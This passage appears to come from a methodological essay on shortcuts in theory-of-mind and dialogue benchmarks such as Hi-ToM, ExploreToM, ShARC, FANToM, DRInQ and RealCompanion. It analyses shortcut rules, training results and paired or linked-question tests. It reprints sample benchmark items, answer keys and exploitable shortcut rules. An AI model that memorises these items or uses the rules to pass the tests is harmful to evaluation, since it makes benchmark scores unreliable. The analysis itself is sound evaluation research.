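
He, Wu and colleagues (2023) used a script to generate the stories in *HI-TOM*. Five people enter a room, and each may move an object before leaving. In half of the stories, some of them then make deceptive claims about where it is. Every story has five questions, from zeroth order ("Where is the pear really?") to fourth order. Each question has 15 options, so guessing scores about 6.7% (*Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs*, 2026). He and colleagues checked that the correct answers were spread fairly evenly over the four quarters of the story, so that a model couldn't succeed by always picking an early or a late location. The rule that Zhong and colleagues found works despite this balance.

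One of the published stories shows why. Emma, Charlotte, Benjamin, Aiden and Isabella enter a workshop and later leave in that order. Emma moves a pear to the blue suitcase before she goes. Aiden later moves it to the blue crate, and Isabella moves it to the red chest. Leaving aside the claims at the end of the story, "blue suitcase" is the correct answer for:

| People in the question | Combinations with the answer "blue suitcase" |
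|---|---|
| One | 3 of 5 |
| Two | 9 of 10 |
| Three | 10 of 10 |
| Four | 5 of 5 |

A chain of beliefs stops changing when the first person in it leaves. Isabella knows that Emma saw nothing after leaving, so Isabella thinks Emma thinks the pear is in the suitcase. Emma doesn't know what Isabella did, so Emma thinks Isabella thinks so too. The more people a question names, the more likely it is to name someone who left early. If a question names four of the five people, chosen at random, there is an 80% chance that the first person to leave is among them. A model could therefore answer most fourth-order questions about such a story by finding where the object was when the first person left, without reading the names in the question. This probably explains why training helped so much with the questions that look hardest.

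Zhong and colleagues word the rule a little differently, and their wording can't be the whole rule. The outermost agent is presumably the first person named in the question. In "Where does Aiden think Emma thinks the pear is?", that is Aiden, who left when the pear was in the crate, so the rule gives the crate. But Aiden knows that Emma last saw the pear in the suitcase, so the correct answer is the suitcase. The rule also fails on a fourth-order example from Lu and colleagues. The outermost agent, Oliver, last leaves the room when a tangerine is in the red drawer, but the listed answer is the blue pantry. The wording also doesn't cover zeroth-order questions, which mention nobody. The program that scored 95% overall, and 99% on third- and fourth-order questions, was probably more specific than its description. Both examples do fit a rule that finds the last scene shared by everyone in the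 question and gives the object's location when the first of them left it.

### Training on a benchmark with shortcuts

To see how shortcuts affect a model during training, Zhong and colleagues trained two sizes of Qwen2.5 on ExploreToM and tested them on both ExploreToM and Hi-ToM. They used three training methods. The first, supervised fine-tuning, teaches the model to reproduce the correct answers. The other two use reinforcement learning, in which the model produces its own answers and receives a reward for correct ones, with or without writing out its reasoning first.

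| Training on ExploreToM | 3B: ExploreToM | 3B: Hi-ToM | 7B: ExploreToM | 7B: Hi-ToM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49.5% | 38.5% | 62.0% | 43.6% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 96.4% | 32.5% | 95.8% | 34.2% |
| Reinforcement learning with reasoning | 93.2% | 31.3% | 94.3% | 35.3% |
| Reinforcement learning without reasoning | 95.8% | 32.0% | 96.1% | 34.0% |

Every trained model scored above 93% on ExploreToM but 6 to 10 points lower on Hi-ToM than before training. The larger model also lost its usual advantage. Zhong and colleagues conclude that the models learned shortcuts instead of theory of mind.

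Part of the fall on Hi-ToM may have a cause other than shortcuts. When the researchers trained a model on OpenToM, which had passed the audit, supervised fine-tuning lowered its score on ToMATO from 67.5% to 56.8%. Narrow training can evidently hurt performance on other tests even when nobody has found a shortcut in the training data. The evidence that shortcuts caused the fall is stronger for reinforcement learning with reasoning, because that method raised the ToMATO score to 70.4% after training on OpenToM but lowered the Hi-ToM score after training on ExploreToM. But these two comparisons use different tests, and a better control would be to train on ExploreToM after removing the items that the rules can solve.

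The trained models also scored a few points above the 91% that the three ExploreToM rules achieve, so they had learned something beyond those rules. Comparing the models' answers with the rules' on the items the rules get wrong would show how closely the models follow the rules.

Lu and colleagues found that performance depended heavily on the training data. They trained the same 3B model on a mixture of ExploreToM items and 2,000 newly generated Hi-ToM-style items, none above third order. After supervised fine-tuning, it scored 87.0% on Hi-ToM, compared with 32.5% for the model trained on ExploreToM alone. It also scored 92.7% on fourth-order questions, although it had seen none in training. However, in many of these stories, fourth-order questions don't need a further step of reasoning, which makes this generalisation less impressive.

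Lu and colleagues also looked at what models wrote before answering. After reinforcement learning, a 1.5B model's responses became 88% shorter while its Hi-ToM accuracy rose from 41% to 79%. Zhong and colleagues had language models grade the reasoning of a model trained on ExploreToM, and the score for logical consistency fell from 4.5 to 1.0 out of 10. Short or incoherent explanations suggest a shortcut but don't prove one, since a model may work out an answer without writing down the steps.

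One of the larger models that Lu and colleagues trained kept writing out who knew what. GPT-4o-mini's accuracy on fourth-order questions rose from 31% to 77% when they gave it this model's reasoning with the conclusions removed. So training on benchmarks with shortcuts doesn't always destroy useful reasoning. But Sarangi and Salam, in *Can Small LLMs Learn a Robust Theory of Mind via RLVR?*, trained small models on combinations of Hi-ToM, ExploreToM and FANToM and found that they struggled to develop a general theory of mind. Hou, Huang and colleagues, in *ToM-Synth*, object to any training on evaluation benchmarks because it leads to narrow overfitting.

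Lai, Zhang and colleagues (2021) ran a more controlled experiment on reading comprehension in *Why Machine Reading Comprehension Models Learn Shortcuts?*. They made an easy and a hard version of each question. In a hard version, the question might be who was named the most influential "music girl", and the passage mentions two people and describes one of them in different words from the question. The easy version drops the other person, so the only person named must be the answer. A small model trained only on hard versions got an F1 score of 69 out of 100 on hard test questions. When 90% of its training questions were easy versions, it scored 55. The models in the study also learned the easy questions earlier in training than the hard ones.

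The two versions are otherwise so similar that a difference in topic or style can't explain the drop. But every easy version replaced a hard one, so the model trained on 90% easy versions had only a tenth as many examples that required the skill being tested. The experiment doesn't separate the effect of having fewer such examples from the harm done by shortcuts.

### What a search for rules misses

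Zhong and colleagues acknowledge that shortcuts may remain in the benchmarks that passed. OpenToM may contain one, since supervised fine-tuning in their study took the 3B model from 51% to 100% on the benchmark's simplest location questions. Those questions may just be easy to learn, but suspiciously good results after training also led the researchers to examine Hi-ToM.

The threshold can also miss a rule that covers few items. If a perfect rule applies to 20% of a benchmark's four-option items and the program guesses at the rest, the overall gain over chance is 0.20 × 0.75 = 0.15, which is too small to count. A model that learned five such rules, each for a different kind of question, would get everything right, yet none of the rules would count as a shortcut. Testing each rule on only the items it covers, and reporting how many there are, solves this problem, as in the list of ExploreToM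 rules.

Cues that pass the audit individually can also fail it when combined. For example, three unrelated cues in two-option items might each point to the correct option 65% of the time. Each beats chance by 0.15 and passes, but choosing the option that most of the cues favour is right 72% of the time, which would fail. A language model asked for simple rules is unlikely to propose that combination, but a model trained on thousands of items could easily learn it. An options-only test with a trained model might detect the combination if all three cues are in the options, though it wouldn't show what the cues are.

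On the other hand, the Hi-ToM pattern would be hard to find with partial-input tests, since the locations are in the story and the correct one depends on the question. The rule in the invented benchmark, where "actually" marks a dropped plan, would also be hard to find this way, but a language model shown a few complete items might well identify the word and suggest the rule. The two methods cover different kinds of shortcut, so it makes sense to use both.

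### The last answer in ShARC

Researchers found rules of this kind in dialogue benchmarks before language models could suggest them. ShARC, from 2018, gives a system a user's question and the official rule it concerns, such as when someone working abroad must keep paying UK National Insurance. The system can ask follow-up questions before it answers "yes", "no" or "irrelevant". It is meant to combine the user's replies with the conditions in the official rule.

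Verma, Sharma and colleagues (2020), in *Neural Conversational QA*, found that among training items with a yes-or-no answer, the correct answer matched the user's last reply 74.6% of the time. This happens because the questions stop once the answer is settled, which is at the first "no" if a benefit requires all three of its conditions, or at the first "yes" if any one of them is enough. Assuming that "yes" and "no" are equally common, repeating the last reply gains 0.25 over chance, and the last reply has a normalised mutual information of 0.18 with the answer, so the pattern would fail both of the later audit's tests.

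Verma and colleagues built a program around this pattern and three others. It answers "irrelevant" if the user has given no background, no follow-up has been asked, and the question shares few words with the rule. Otherwise, if the rule has more conditions than the system has asked about, it turns the next condition into a question. In all other cases, it repeats the user's last reply. They compared the program with three neural models, first on the original conversations and then on a version with the follow-up questions and replies shuffled in about a fifth of the items. They scored each system on how often it chose correctly between answering "yes", "no" or "irrelevant" and asking another question.

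| System | Original | Partly shuffled |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-written program | 63.7% | 58.5% |
| BERT-QA | 68.6% | 63.4% |
| E3 | 67.6% | 63.5% |
| BiSon | 66.0% | 61.5% |

The program came within five points of the best model without interpreting the rule. Shuffling the replies lowered the neural models' accuracy by 4 to 5 points, almost as much as the program's, although it should make no difference to a system that combines all the replies, since the replies themselves are unchanged. The whole loss came from the fifth of the items that were shuffled, so accuracy on those items must have fallen by 20 to 25 points.

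Some of that could be a reaction to strange input, because shuffling produces conversations in which the system keeps asking questions after the answer is settled. When Verma and colleagues also altered the training conversations, BERT-QA scored 66.5% on the original version and 66.3% on the shuffled one. The model could therefore learn not to depend on the order of the replies, with a loss of only 2 points on the original conversations.

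### When the rule is part of the intended inference

Verma and colleagues point out that their patterns also occur in real conversations. When someone fails a required condition, their last "no" is why the answer is "no". A system that relies on that last "no" has used the right evidence, even if it would be wrong about a rule with exceptions.

The same objection applies to much of the theory-of-mind audit. In the classic false-belief test, Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves, and Anne moves it to a box. Sally will look in the basket because that is where the marble was when she left. A rule that gives the object's location when someone leaves therefore fairly describes what first-order questions are meant to test. Two of the ToMi rules are even harder to call shortcuts. The correct answer to "Where is the apple really?" is the apple's final location, so giving the last container is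 the right way to answer. These rules show that many ToMi questions don't test beliefs, but a model that follows them hasn't skipped anything the questions require.

The higher-order Hi-ToM questions differ because He and colleagues meant them to require reasoning through each person's view in turn. A model that looks only for the first departure skips that reasoning. But in stories without claims or return visits, a rule based on the first departure among the people in the question always gives the right answer, and someone who understood the situation well might use it to save time. The main problem is that the stories seldom let people's beliefs about one another diverge in more complicated ways.

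*Mind Your Theory*, by Wagner, Alon and colleagues, gives a reason to think such questions reveal little about theory of mind, even if a model answers them properly. It divides theory of mind into two steps: deciding whether and how deeply to think about other minds, and then making the correct inference. It argues that many benchmarks neglect the first step. When a question asks where Aiden thinks Emma thinks the pear is, the model doesn't have to decide whether or how deeply to think about other minds. The question in the Ana item, by contrast, doesn't mention Leo or the car.

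Accuracy alone can't show whether a rule is a shortcut, because the intended inference would also score highly. The two differ in how their answers change when the facts change. If Emma watches through the window while Aiden moves the pear, her belief changes, but a rule based only on when she left still gives the suitcase as the answer. If a ShARC user satisfies the last condition after failing an earlier required one, repeating the last reply gives the wrong decision. A high score can favour one explanation over the other only if the benchmark has enough items like these, where the rule and the inference lead to different answers.

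## Changing the dialogue and asking linked questions

Two further tests help separate shortcuts from the intended inference without removing any part of the item. In a paired test, the researcher changes one fact in the dialogue history so that the correct answer changes, then checks whether the model's answer changes to match. In a linked-question test, several questions depend on the same inference, and a model gets credit only if it answers all of them correctly.

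### One changed fact in the history

In turn 1 of the running example, Ana says she will drive to the coast tomorrow, but only if Leo returns the car. Suppose in a second version she already has the car and says Leo will come along if he is free. The rest of the dialogue and the balanced options stay the same.

| | Original version | Changed version |
|---|---|---|
| Turn 1 | Ana will drive to the coast if Leo returns the car | Ana will drive to the coast, and Leo will join her if he is free |
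| Turn 9 | Leo is away until Sunday, and Ana had better find a book | The same |
| Correct answer | A: Stay in with a book and miss the coast | C: Take a book along to the coast |

In the changed version, the trip goes ahead and the book makes up for the lack of company. A reader who reads only the last two turns sees the same words both times and has no reason to change the answer. Choosing A twice gets one of the two items right, and choosing B twice gets neither. Either way, the reader's pair score, the share of pairs with both items right, is zero.

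An unsure reader might give different answers by luck. Let *a* be the probability that the reader chooses A and *c* the probability of choosing C. These are the same for both versions, because the local context is the same. The expected scores are then

item accuracy = (*a* + *c*) / 2

pair score = *a* × *c*

Since *a* + *c* cannot exceed 1, a reader that uses only the local context can average at most 50% on items and 25% on pairs. Random guessing among four options averages 25% on items and 6.25% on pairs.

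A model that sometimes uses the history scores in between. If it draws the inference in half of the pairs and answers A for both versions in the rest, it gets 75% of the items right but only 50% of the pairs.

An edit to the dialogue can become a cue. If "only if" appeared in every version where someone cancels a plan, a model could learn to rely on the phrase instead of making the inference. The researcher should use the same phrases in other pairs where they lead to the opposite answer. Some edits should also keep the answer the same, such as replacing Ana's car with a van, to catch models that change their answer after any edit.

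### Why averages hide the failures

Vashistha, Bibhuti and colleagues (2025), in *PragWorld*, made small edits to dialogues from CICERO and from GRICE, a collection of computer-generated conversations about topics such as who left which fruit in which room. They negated a verb, swapped two objects or changed "all" to "some", then asked a yes-or-no question. Only some of the edits changed the answer.

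GPT-3.5's accuracy was nearly the same on the original items (71.4%) and the altered ones (70.9%), but it answered an original and all its altered versions correctly in only 42.9% of cases. It got 94% of the "no" items right and 53% of the "yes" items, which suggests a habit of answering "no". Always answering "no" would get one item right in every pair whose answer changes.

A strict score also falls just because the model has more chances to make a mistake. A model with 71% accuracy and unrelated errors would answer all five versions of an item correctly only 18% of the time. GPT-3.5's 42.9% therefore suggests inconsistency but doesn't prove that it ignored the edits.

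Zhong and colleagues used similar edits to check models that they had trained on benchmarks that passed their shortcut audit. GPT-5 found the words that determined the answer, such as "like", and rewrote them so that the answer changed. These are the results for ToMATO:

| Qwen2.5-7B | Original | Rewritten | Originally correct items still correct after the rewrite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not trained on ToMATO | 69.0% | 68.0% | 54% to 99% |
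| Supervised fine-tuning | 87.9% | 73.8% | 70% to 84% |
| Reinforcement learning with reasoning | 90.0% | 85.3% | 84% to 95% |

The last column gives a range because the two averages don't determine the overlap. The overlap is smallest when the model's errors on the two versions fall on different pairs as far as possible:

lowest possible share = (original accuracy + rewritten accuracy − 1) / original accuracy

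Zhong and colleagues report only this lower limit. The upper limit is the rewritten accuracy divided by the original accuracy. They had the answers to both versions of each item, so they could have counted the overlap directly. The untrained model's accuracy fell by only one point, but it may have failed the rewritten versions of nearly half the items it first got right.

Supervised fine-tuning added 19 points on the original items but only 6 on the rewritten ones, whereas reinforcement learning added 21 and 17. Some rewrites were ambiguous, and Zhong and colleagues attribute to them most of the errors that remained after reinforcement learning. But ambiguity can't easily explain the whole 14-point drop from original to rewritten items after supervised fine-tuning, because the other two models lost much less on the same rewrites.

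A pair can also differ at the end of the dialogue. Dokme and Heck (2026), in *Lost with a Map*, built pairs of booking conversations that mention the same two values, such as two possible days, and differ only in a final cue about which one applies. The share of pairs that models got right ranged from 2.7% for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to 72.1% for a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. Tossing a coin for each item would get 25% of pairs right, so the Qwen model must usually have given the same answer to both versions. Because the cue is in the local context, these pairs test whether a model acts on an update, but not whether it uses a remark from much earlier, as the Ana pair does.

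### DRInQ: the same question in different situations

In *DRInQ*, Arai and Ren (2026) apply a similar idea to implied meaning. They keep the wording of a question fixed and change the situation in which someone asks it. "Don't you feel cold?" can be a plain enquiry, a criticism or an offer. When a timid house guest asks it of a host sitting beside an open, drafty window, it means "Please close the window."

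They generated the items in five steps:

1. They chose 30 everyday questions by hand, and GPT-4o expanded these to 300.
2. GPT-4o wrote down what each question would mean without any context.
3. Arai and Ren ranked a list of possible intents, such as scolding, offering and apologising, by how far each was from that default meaning.
4. For the most distant intents, GPT-4o wrote three short situations each, with the comment that the question would imply there. It declined if the question could not plausibly serve the intent.
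5. Each item combined one situation with five options: the comment written for it, the default meaning, and three comments written for other situations.

Five people then answered each item. Arai and Ren kept an item only if at least four chose the same option, which became the correct answer even if GPT-4o had intended another. This left 819 items. The rule is fairly strict, since five people guessing at random among five options would meet it only 3.4% of the time.

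From the 819, Arai and Ren selected 400 hard items, on which people had tended to disagree with the model or to reject the answer GPT-4o had intended. They tested 12 models on them, including these:

| | Accuracy on the 400 hard items |
|---|---|
| People, on average | 88% |
| o3 | 67% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 65% |
| GPT-5 | 62% |
| GPT-4o | 62% |
| GPT-5-nano | 45% |
| Guessing | 20% |

The introduction to *DRInQ* gives GPT-4o 76% and calls it the best model, which conflicts with these detailed results.

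The 21-point gap between people and o3 is partly due to how Arai and Ren chose the items. An answer counts as correct only if at least four in five annotators agree on it, so if the human average comes from those same annotators, as it seems to, it could not have been below 80%. Choosing items on which people and a model disagreed also lowers the scores of any models that tend to answer the same way as that model. On the whole set, GPT-4o scored 82%.

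Arai and Ren found that models often read too much into one detail, such as a speaker's confident tone. In one item, an older sibling confidently asks a younger one, who is struggling with heavy groceries, "Do you need me to carry some of your shopping?" People took this as an offer of help, but a model chose "You clearly can't handle that by yourself." Adding instructions, such as to consider the literal question first and then the situation, raised GPT-5-nano's score on the whole set from 41% to 73%. Much of its original shortfall therefore came from how it approached the task.

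Arai and Ren argue that the answers can't be identified from wording alone, because every wrong option fits the same question in another situation. But the situation and the correct option can still share words. In the house guest item, both contain "window", and none of the other four options repeats a distinctive word from the situation, so a word-matching program would get it right. Scoring pairs wouldn't remove this cue, because such a program changes its answer whenever the situation changes. DRInQ's situations are also one-sentence descriptions placed next to the question, so a high score doesn't show that a model can use a long dialogue.

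### Altered false-belief items and reasoning models

The best-known altered items come from theory-of-mind research. In a classic false-belief task, someone finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate" and wrongly believes it contains chocolate. In 2023 the cognitive scientist Tomer Ullman made the bag transparent, so the person could see the popcorn. GPT-3.5 passed many of the original tasks but failed altered versions like this one, as *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) describes.

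*Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* (De Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn, 2026) repeated the exercise with reasoning models, which write out a chain of thought before answering. It used 14 newly written items based on the same principles as Ullman's, because newer models may have been trained on the originals. An answer earned a full point if the answer and the reasoning were both right, and half a point if it came close or if the model corrected itself when questioned.

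| Points | Transparent container (2 items) | Object on top, not inside (2 items) | Other alterations (10 items) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude, with reasoning | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0 | 0 | 9 |
| Grok-3-mini | 0 | 0 | 9 |
| GPT-5 | 1 | 0 | 8.5 |
| Claude, without reasoning | 0 | 0 | 7 |

Reasoning helped Claude on most alterations but made no difference on the standard false-belief tasks, where Claude had a perfect score with or without it. In one altered item, Jake puts toys in a shoe box, closes it and labels it "nike shoes" himself. Without reasoning, Claude answered that Jake believes the box contains shoes, and corrected itself only when asked why.

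Reasoning didn't help when the change let the person see the object. In one item, Adu leaves a flower on a chest and goes to school, and Lin moves it onto a suitcase. When Adu comes back, the flower is in plain view. Claude called this a classic false-belief task and answered that Adu would look on the chest.

De Haan and colleagues suggest that such items require picturing the scene, which is easy for people but not for language models. Claude's explanation also fits a simpler account, in which the model recognised a familiar story and gave its usual answer. The study doesn't establish which account is correct, and it reports no human scores for the new items. Some people might also say that Adu would first look where he left the flower.

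Other results that de Haan and colleagues reprint, from a 2025 study by Hyunwoo Kim and others, favour the simpler account. The study used a reworded version of ToMi, in which a person misses an object being moved in the false-belief items and has a correct belief in the true-belief items.

| Model | False-belief items | True-belief items | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 38.5% | 80.5% | 59.5% |
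| o3-mini, low effort | 62.5% | 65.5% | 64.0% |
| o3-mini, medium effort | 90.5% | 38.5% | 64.5% |
| o3-mini, high effort | 99.5% | 28.5% | 64.0% |
| o1, low effort | 98.5% | 37.0% | 67.8% |
| o1, high effort | 97.0% | 49.0% | 73.0% |

As o3-mini spent more effort on reasoning, its average score stayed the same, but it increasingly answered as if the person were mistaken. At high effort, it could have got at most 28.5% of matched pairs right. More effort improved o1's true-belief score, so reasoning doesn't inevitably produce this bias. Both models were nearly perfect on false beliefs, so a test of those alone would have missed their errors on true beliefs.

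One possible cause is a mechanism that isn't specific to beliefs. In *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task Using Domain-General Mechanisms*, Sahin, Webb and Frankland (2026) studied the internals of a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model and found components that track whether a representation differs from the current state of the world. The same pattern appeared for out-of-date photographs, which involve no one's point of view. Such a mechanism could register that the flower has moved since Adu left without registering that he can now see it, though this link is speculative.

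### FANToM: several questions about one missed remark

*FANToM* (Kim, Sclar and colleagues, 2023) uses linked questions. It has 256 computer-written conversations in which up to five people make small talk while others come and go. In one, Linda tells David and Sally that she has a golden retriever while Kailey is away getting a coffee. Kailey then returns and asks what they are discussing, but nobody mentions the breed again.

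Kim and colleagues had GPT-4 identify what the absent person had missed and write a factual question about it, here "What is the breed of Linda's dog?" From each factual question they made six types of theory-of-mind question:

| Type | Example | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Belief, in the model's own words | What breed would Kailey think Linda's dog is? | She does not know |
| Belief, with two options | The same | Kailey does not know the breed |
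| Who can answer, as a list | Who knows the correct answer to the factual question? | Linda, David, Sally |
| Who can answer, yes or no | Does David know the correct answer? | Yes |
| Who has the information, as a list | Given that the dog is a golden retriever, who knows this? | Linda, David, Sally |
| Who has the information, yes or no | Does Sally know this? | Yes |

All six depend on working out who was there when Linda mentioned the breed. The "All" score counts a set as correct only if the model answers every question in it correctly, excluding the free-text belief question. Guessing almost never succeeds, because a set contains seven or eight yes-or-no questions on average.

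GPT-4 chose the right belief 73.3% of the time but gave a fully correct list in fewer than 38% of cases. Its "All" score was 12.3, compared with 87.5 for people. Kim and colleagues call such partial success illusory theory of mind, because a model that knew who heard the remark should be able to answer every version of the question.

The comparison is a little unfair to GPT-4. The human score leaves out the yes-or-no questions, which Kim and colleagues considered redundant for people who had already given the lists, so people had fewer chances to make a mistake. The human score also comes from only 32 sets, each answered by one student. GPT-4 did better when told to think step by step, scoring 26.6. A later version of GPT-4 scored lower both with and without this instruction.

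### The 2026 rerun

In a 2026 rerun on 174 of FANToM's 870 question sets, GPT-5.5 scored 67.4 on the "All" metric. Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro each scored above 60. Newer models have since come out, so these scores don't show how well the newest models do.

| Model | "All" score |
|---|---|
| GPT-4, 2023 | 12.3 |
| GPT-4, 2023, told to think step by step | 26.6 |
| o3-mini, high effort, 2025 | 1.9 |
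| DeepSeek R1, 2025 | 37.9 |
| o1-preview, 2025 | 44.4 |
| GPT-5.5, 2026 | 67.4 |
| People, 2023 | 87.5 |

The 2025 scores also come from the study by Hyunwoo Kim and others. De Haan and colleagues argue that reasoning helps most on FANToM because its scoring penalizes inconsistent answers, but o3-mini's results show that reasoning alone isn't enough.

The rise from 12.3 to 67.4 somewhat overstates the progress. Current models usually reason before answering, so 26.6 is a fairer starting point. The rerun also used a small language model, GPT-5.4-nano, to mark the answers. The original program looked for set phrases such as "does not know" and may have rejected correct answers that were worded differently.

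The remaining gap between GPT-5.5 and people is 20 points, but with only 32 human sets it could plausibly be from about 7 to 33. The strict scoring also widens the gap. A set has about 12 questions, so a model that got each one right 97% of the time, with unrelated errors, would score only 69.

As in 2023, models did better at choosing between two beliefs than at listing everyone who knew something. Some errors were clear failures to track who was present. In one conversation, Josue describes volunteering in a village in Ecuador before Nathaniel arrives, and Claude Opus 4.8 treated Nathaniel as if he had heard the story. GPT-5.5 tended to make the opposite error, leaving people off the list unless the dialogue made their knowledge explicit.

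Other answers counted as errors only because the item was faulty. In one set, Collin explains his family's New Year's Eve tradition while Elena is there. Elena leaves. Later Nina comes in and says she is back, and Collin greets her as Elena. According to the answer key, Collin believes Nina doesn't know the tradition. The model answered that he believes she does, because he has apparently mistaken her for Elena, which is at least as good a reading.

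The mix-up probably comes from how Kim and colleagues generated the conversations. Their instruction for adding a speaker always included the phrase "comes back", which would lead a newcomer to announce a return. They removed the question sets that human checkers flagged, about 8.6% of the total, but this one evidently got through. Nobody has counted the remaining faulty sets. If 10% of sets were faulty, a perfect reader might score only 90.

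### How a benchmark built against shortcuts was flagged for them

Kim and colleagues took several precautions against shortcuts in FANToM. They used conversations instead of stories, which often contain explicit hints such as "Carlos did not see this". They also made the wrong belief options share more words with the conversation than the correct ones do, so that word matching would fail. FANToM still failed the audit by Zhong and colleagues.

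The two findings are compatible because each rule from the audit applies to a single type of question. Kailey leaves and returns, so her name appears in the short version of the conversation, and the rule that looks for a person's name wrongly classifies her as knowing the breed. The set is about Kailey, and one wrong answer is enough to fail it. The "does not provide" rule works on the factual questions, which don't count towards the "All" score. A high score on one type of FANToM question is therefore weak evidence of theory of mind, but these rules would add almost nothing to the "All" score.

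Other shortcuts might contribute more. If wrong belief options always share more words with the conversation, choosing the option that shares fewer words is a shortcut too. Kim and colleagues trained Flan-T5-XL, a much smaller model than GPT-4, on some of FANToM's topics and tested it on the others. Its accuracy on the two-option belief questions rose from 30.5% to 93.4%, about the same as people's. Its "All" score rose from 0.1 to 53.7, twice GPT-4's best. The model may have learned to track who was present, but it may also have learned patterns common to conversations written by the same program.

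Linked questions also can't detect a shortcut that supplies the fact they all depend on. In both examples that Kim and colleagues print in full, someone announces "I'm back", and the people who know the answer are exactly those who spoke before that announcement. A program that listed these speakers could answer every question in the set without understanding what anyone said. It would fail if an earlier speaker had left before the crucial remark, so a benchmark needs enough such cases to expose the shortcut.

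Whether this program would be taking a shortcut depends on what FANToM is meant to measure. Noticing who was present is the right way to work out who heard a remark, but it is only part of reasoning about beliefs. *Algorithmic Primitives of Theory of Mind Benchmarks* (2026) proposes separating the two with a tool called PDDL-MIND, which reads the text and tracks events so that the model only has to reason about beliefs. Scores on theory-of-mind benchmarks rose substantially when models used the tool. If a benchmark becomes easy once a tool has tracked the events, its difficulty was mostly in the tracking, and a low score is weak evidence of whether a model can reason about what other people believe.

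## Splitting a score by which items need the history

A rise in a model's average score after researchers add the older turns of a dialogue doesn't show that the model used those turns to make inferences. Most benchmarks mix items that need the history with items that the local context already settles, and adding older turns can change the score on both.

### The identity behind an average gain

Let *π* be the share of items that need the history, *γ*₁ the average gain on those items when the model receives it, and *γ*₀ the average gain on all the others. The gain over the whole benchmark is then

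*G* = *πγ*₁ + (1 − *π*)*γ*₀

This is a weighted average, so it holds for any score averaged over items. Only *γ*₁ shows whether the history helps on the items that need it, and *G* alone does not determine *γ*₁.

For example, suppose two benchmarks each have 1,000 four-option items, of which 200 need the history. The same model answers both sets of items, first with only the last two turns of each dialogue and then with the full dialogue.

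| | Benchmark 1: last turns | Benchmark 1: full history | Benchmark 2: last turns | Benchmark 2: full history |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 items that need the history | 25% | 75% | 25% | 25% |
| 800 items that do not | 80% | 80% | 80% | 92.5% |
| All items | 69% | 79% | 69% | 79% |

The history adds 10 points in both cases. In the first benchmark, the whole gain comes from the 20% of items that need the history, where the score rises by 50 points (0.2 × 50). In the second, it comes from the other 80%, where the score rises by 12.5 points (0.8 × 12.5), and the model is still guessing on every item that needs the history.

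The two parts can also cancel out and leave a truncation curve flat. That would happen here if the history raised the score by 40 points on the 200 items and lowered it by 10 points on the 800.

To split a score, a researcher has to label each item by whether it needs the history, then average the two groups separately. Agarwal and colleagues did something similar with the 97 Visual Dialog questions that people said they couldn't answer without the conversation.

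### RealCompanion

In *RealCompanion*, Behnam, Huang and colleagues (2026) applied this split to real conversations. They released ten people's chats with an AI companion app, a total of 27,218 messages over periods of 36 to 120 days. A language model rewrote every message to remove identifying details. Each test item is a message from one of the ten people, and the task is to write the companion's reply.

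The researchers labelled the items in five steps:

1. A model states what the message refers to and where that information would be found.
2. A search retrieves earlier messages or recorded facts about the person, and a check drops those that don't support the reference.
3. Fixed rules classify the item by what is left.
4. A model writes a reference reply using only the message and the context that is left.
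5. A model checks the reply against that context.

In one item, the participant says Julian is exactly their standard. The reference reply mentions Julian's smile and hugs, which the participant had described days earlier.

In a random sample of 1,169 messages, only 40 (3.4%) needed anything from outside the current thread. Another 86.3% referred to something within the thread, and 10.3% referred to nothing earlier at all. The researchers then searched the participants' remaining messages and found 364 more usable items that needed something from outside the thread. Across all 404 items, the furthest message needed was typically more than 2,000 messages back. The last 100 messages contained everything needed for only 8% of the items.

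### Where the gain came from

A Gemini model wrote replies to all 1,533 items under five conditions. A second model then scored each reply from 0 to 2 for how much of the reference reply's substance it conveyed.

| What the model received with the message | Average score |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.431 |
| The last three messages | 1.622 |
| The messages recorded as needed | 1.763 |
| Ten messages found by keyword search | 1.426 |
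| The last ten messages | 1.625 |

The most important comparison is between the second and third rows. On the random sample, replacing the last three messages with the recorded ones raised the score by 0.108. Behnam and colleagues split this gain by whether the item needed anything from outside the thread, and split the gain on the larger set, which includes the 364 extra items, in the same way.

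| | Share that need it (*π*) | Gain on those (*γ*₁) | Gain on the rest (*γ*₀) | Average gain (*G*) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random sample | 3.4% | 0.125 | 0.107 | 0.108 |
| Random sample and extra items | 26.4% | 0.233 | 0.107 | 0.140 |

In the random sample, messages that needed no memory contributed 0.104 of the 0.108, or 96%. In the larger set, they contributed 56%. The model and conditions were the same, so the difference comes entirely from the choice of items.

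The recorded messages helped even with items that needed nothing from outside the thread. For those items, the recorded context is just the part of the recent conversation that the reference reply relies on, and a model that receives the same context as the writer of the reference reply is likely to write something similar. The last three messages can also distract the model. On the 120 messages that referred to nothing earlier, the model brought up a past detail in 47% of its replies when it had the last three messages, compared with 29% when it had the recorded ones.

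The 0.104 gain mostly reflects a better choice of recent messages, so it is not evidence that old messages improve ordinary replies. This makes RealCompanion a good example of a misleading average gain. But the 96% applies only to this pair of conditions, and adding older turns to a fixed recent window would give a different split.

### Why the gain on dependent items was larger

Of the 404 items that needed something from outside the thread, 167 have a reference reply that uses that material. On those 167 items, the recorded messages raised the score by 0.455, more than three times the 0.125 gain in the random sample.

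One reason is that an item can be labeled as needing a memory even if its reference reply doesn't contain that memory. A message may refer to an old event when the natural response is "That sounds fun." The gain over all 404 items was 0.233, so the gain on the 237 items whose reference reply doesn't use the old material must have been only about 0.08.

Another reason is that the ten messages before an item often contained the needed information. One of the researchers read these messages for the 40 cases from the random sample and judged that in 25 of them they already stated what the item's message presupposed. Without those 25 cases, the share of messages that need older material falls from 3.4% to 1.3%, and the gain on the remaining 15 rises to 0.333.

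The random-sample figure also rests on very little data. The gain of 0.125 over all 40 items and the gain of 0.333 over 15 of them both total five points, so the other 25 items contributed no net gain. A one-point change in the score of a single reply would move the 0.125 by 0.025.

The 0.455 is the better estimate of how much the right messages help when a good reply has to use them. But multiplying it by 3.4% would not give a good estimate of the benefit in everyday use, because most of the messages in that 3.4% don't need such a reply.

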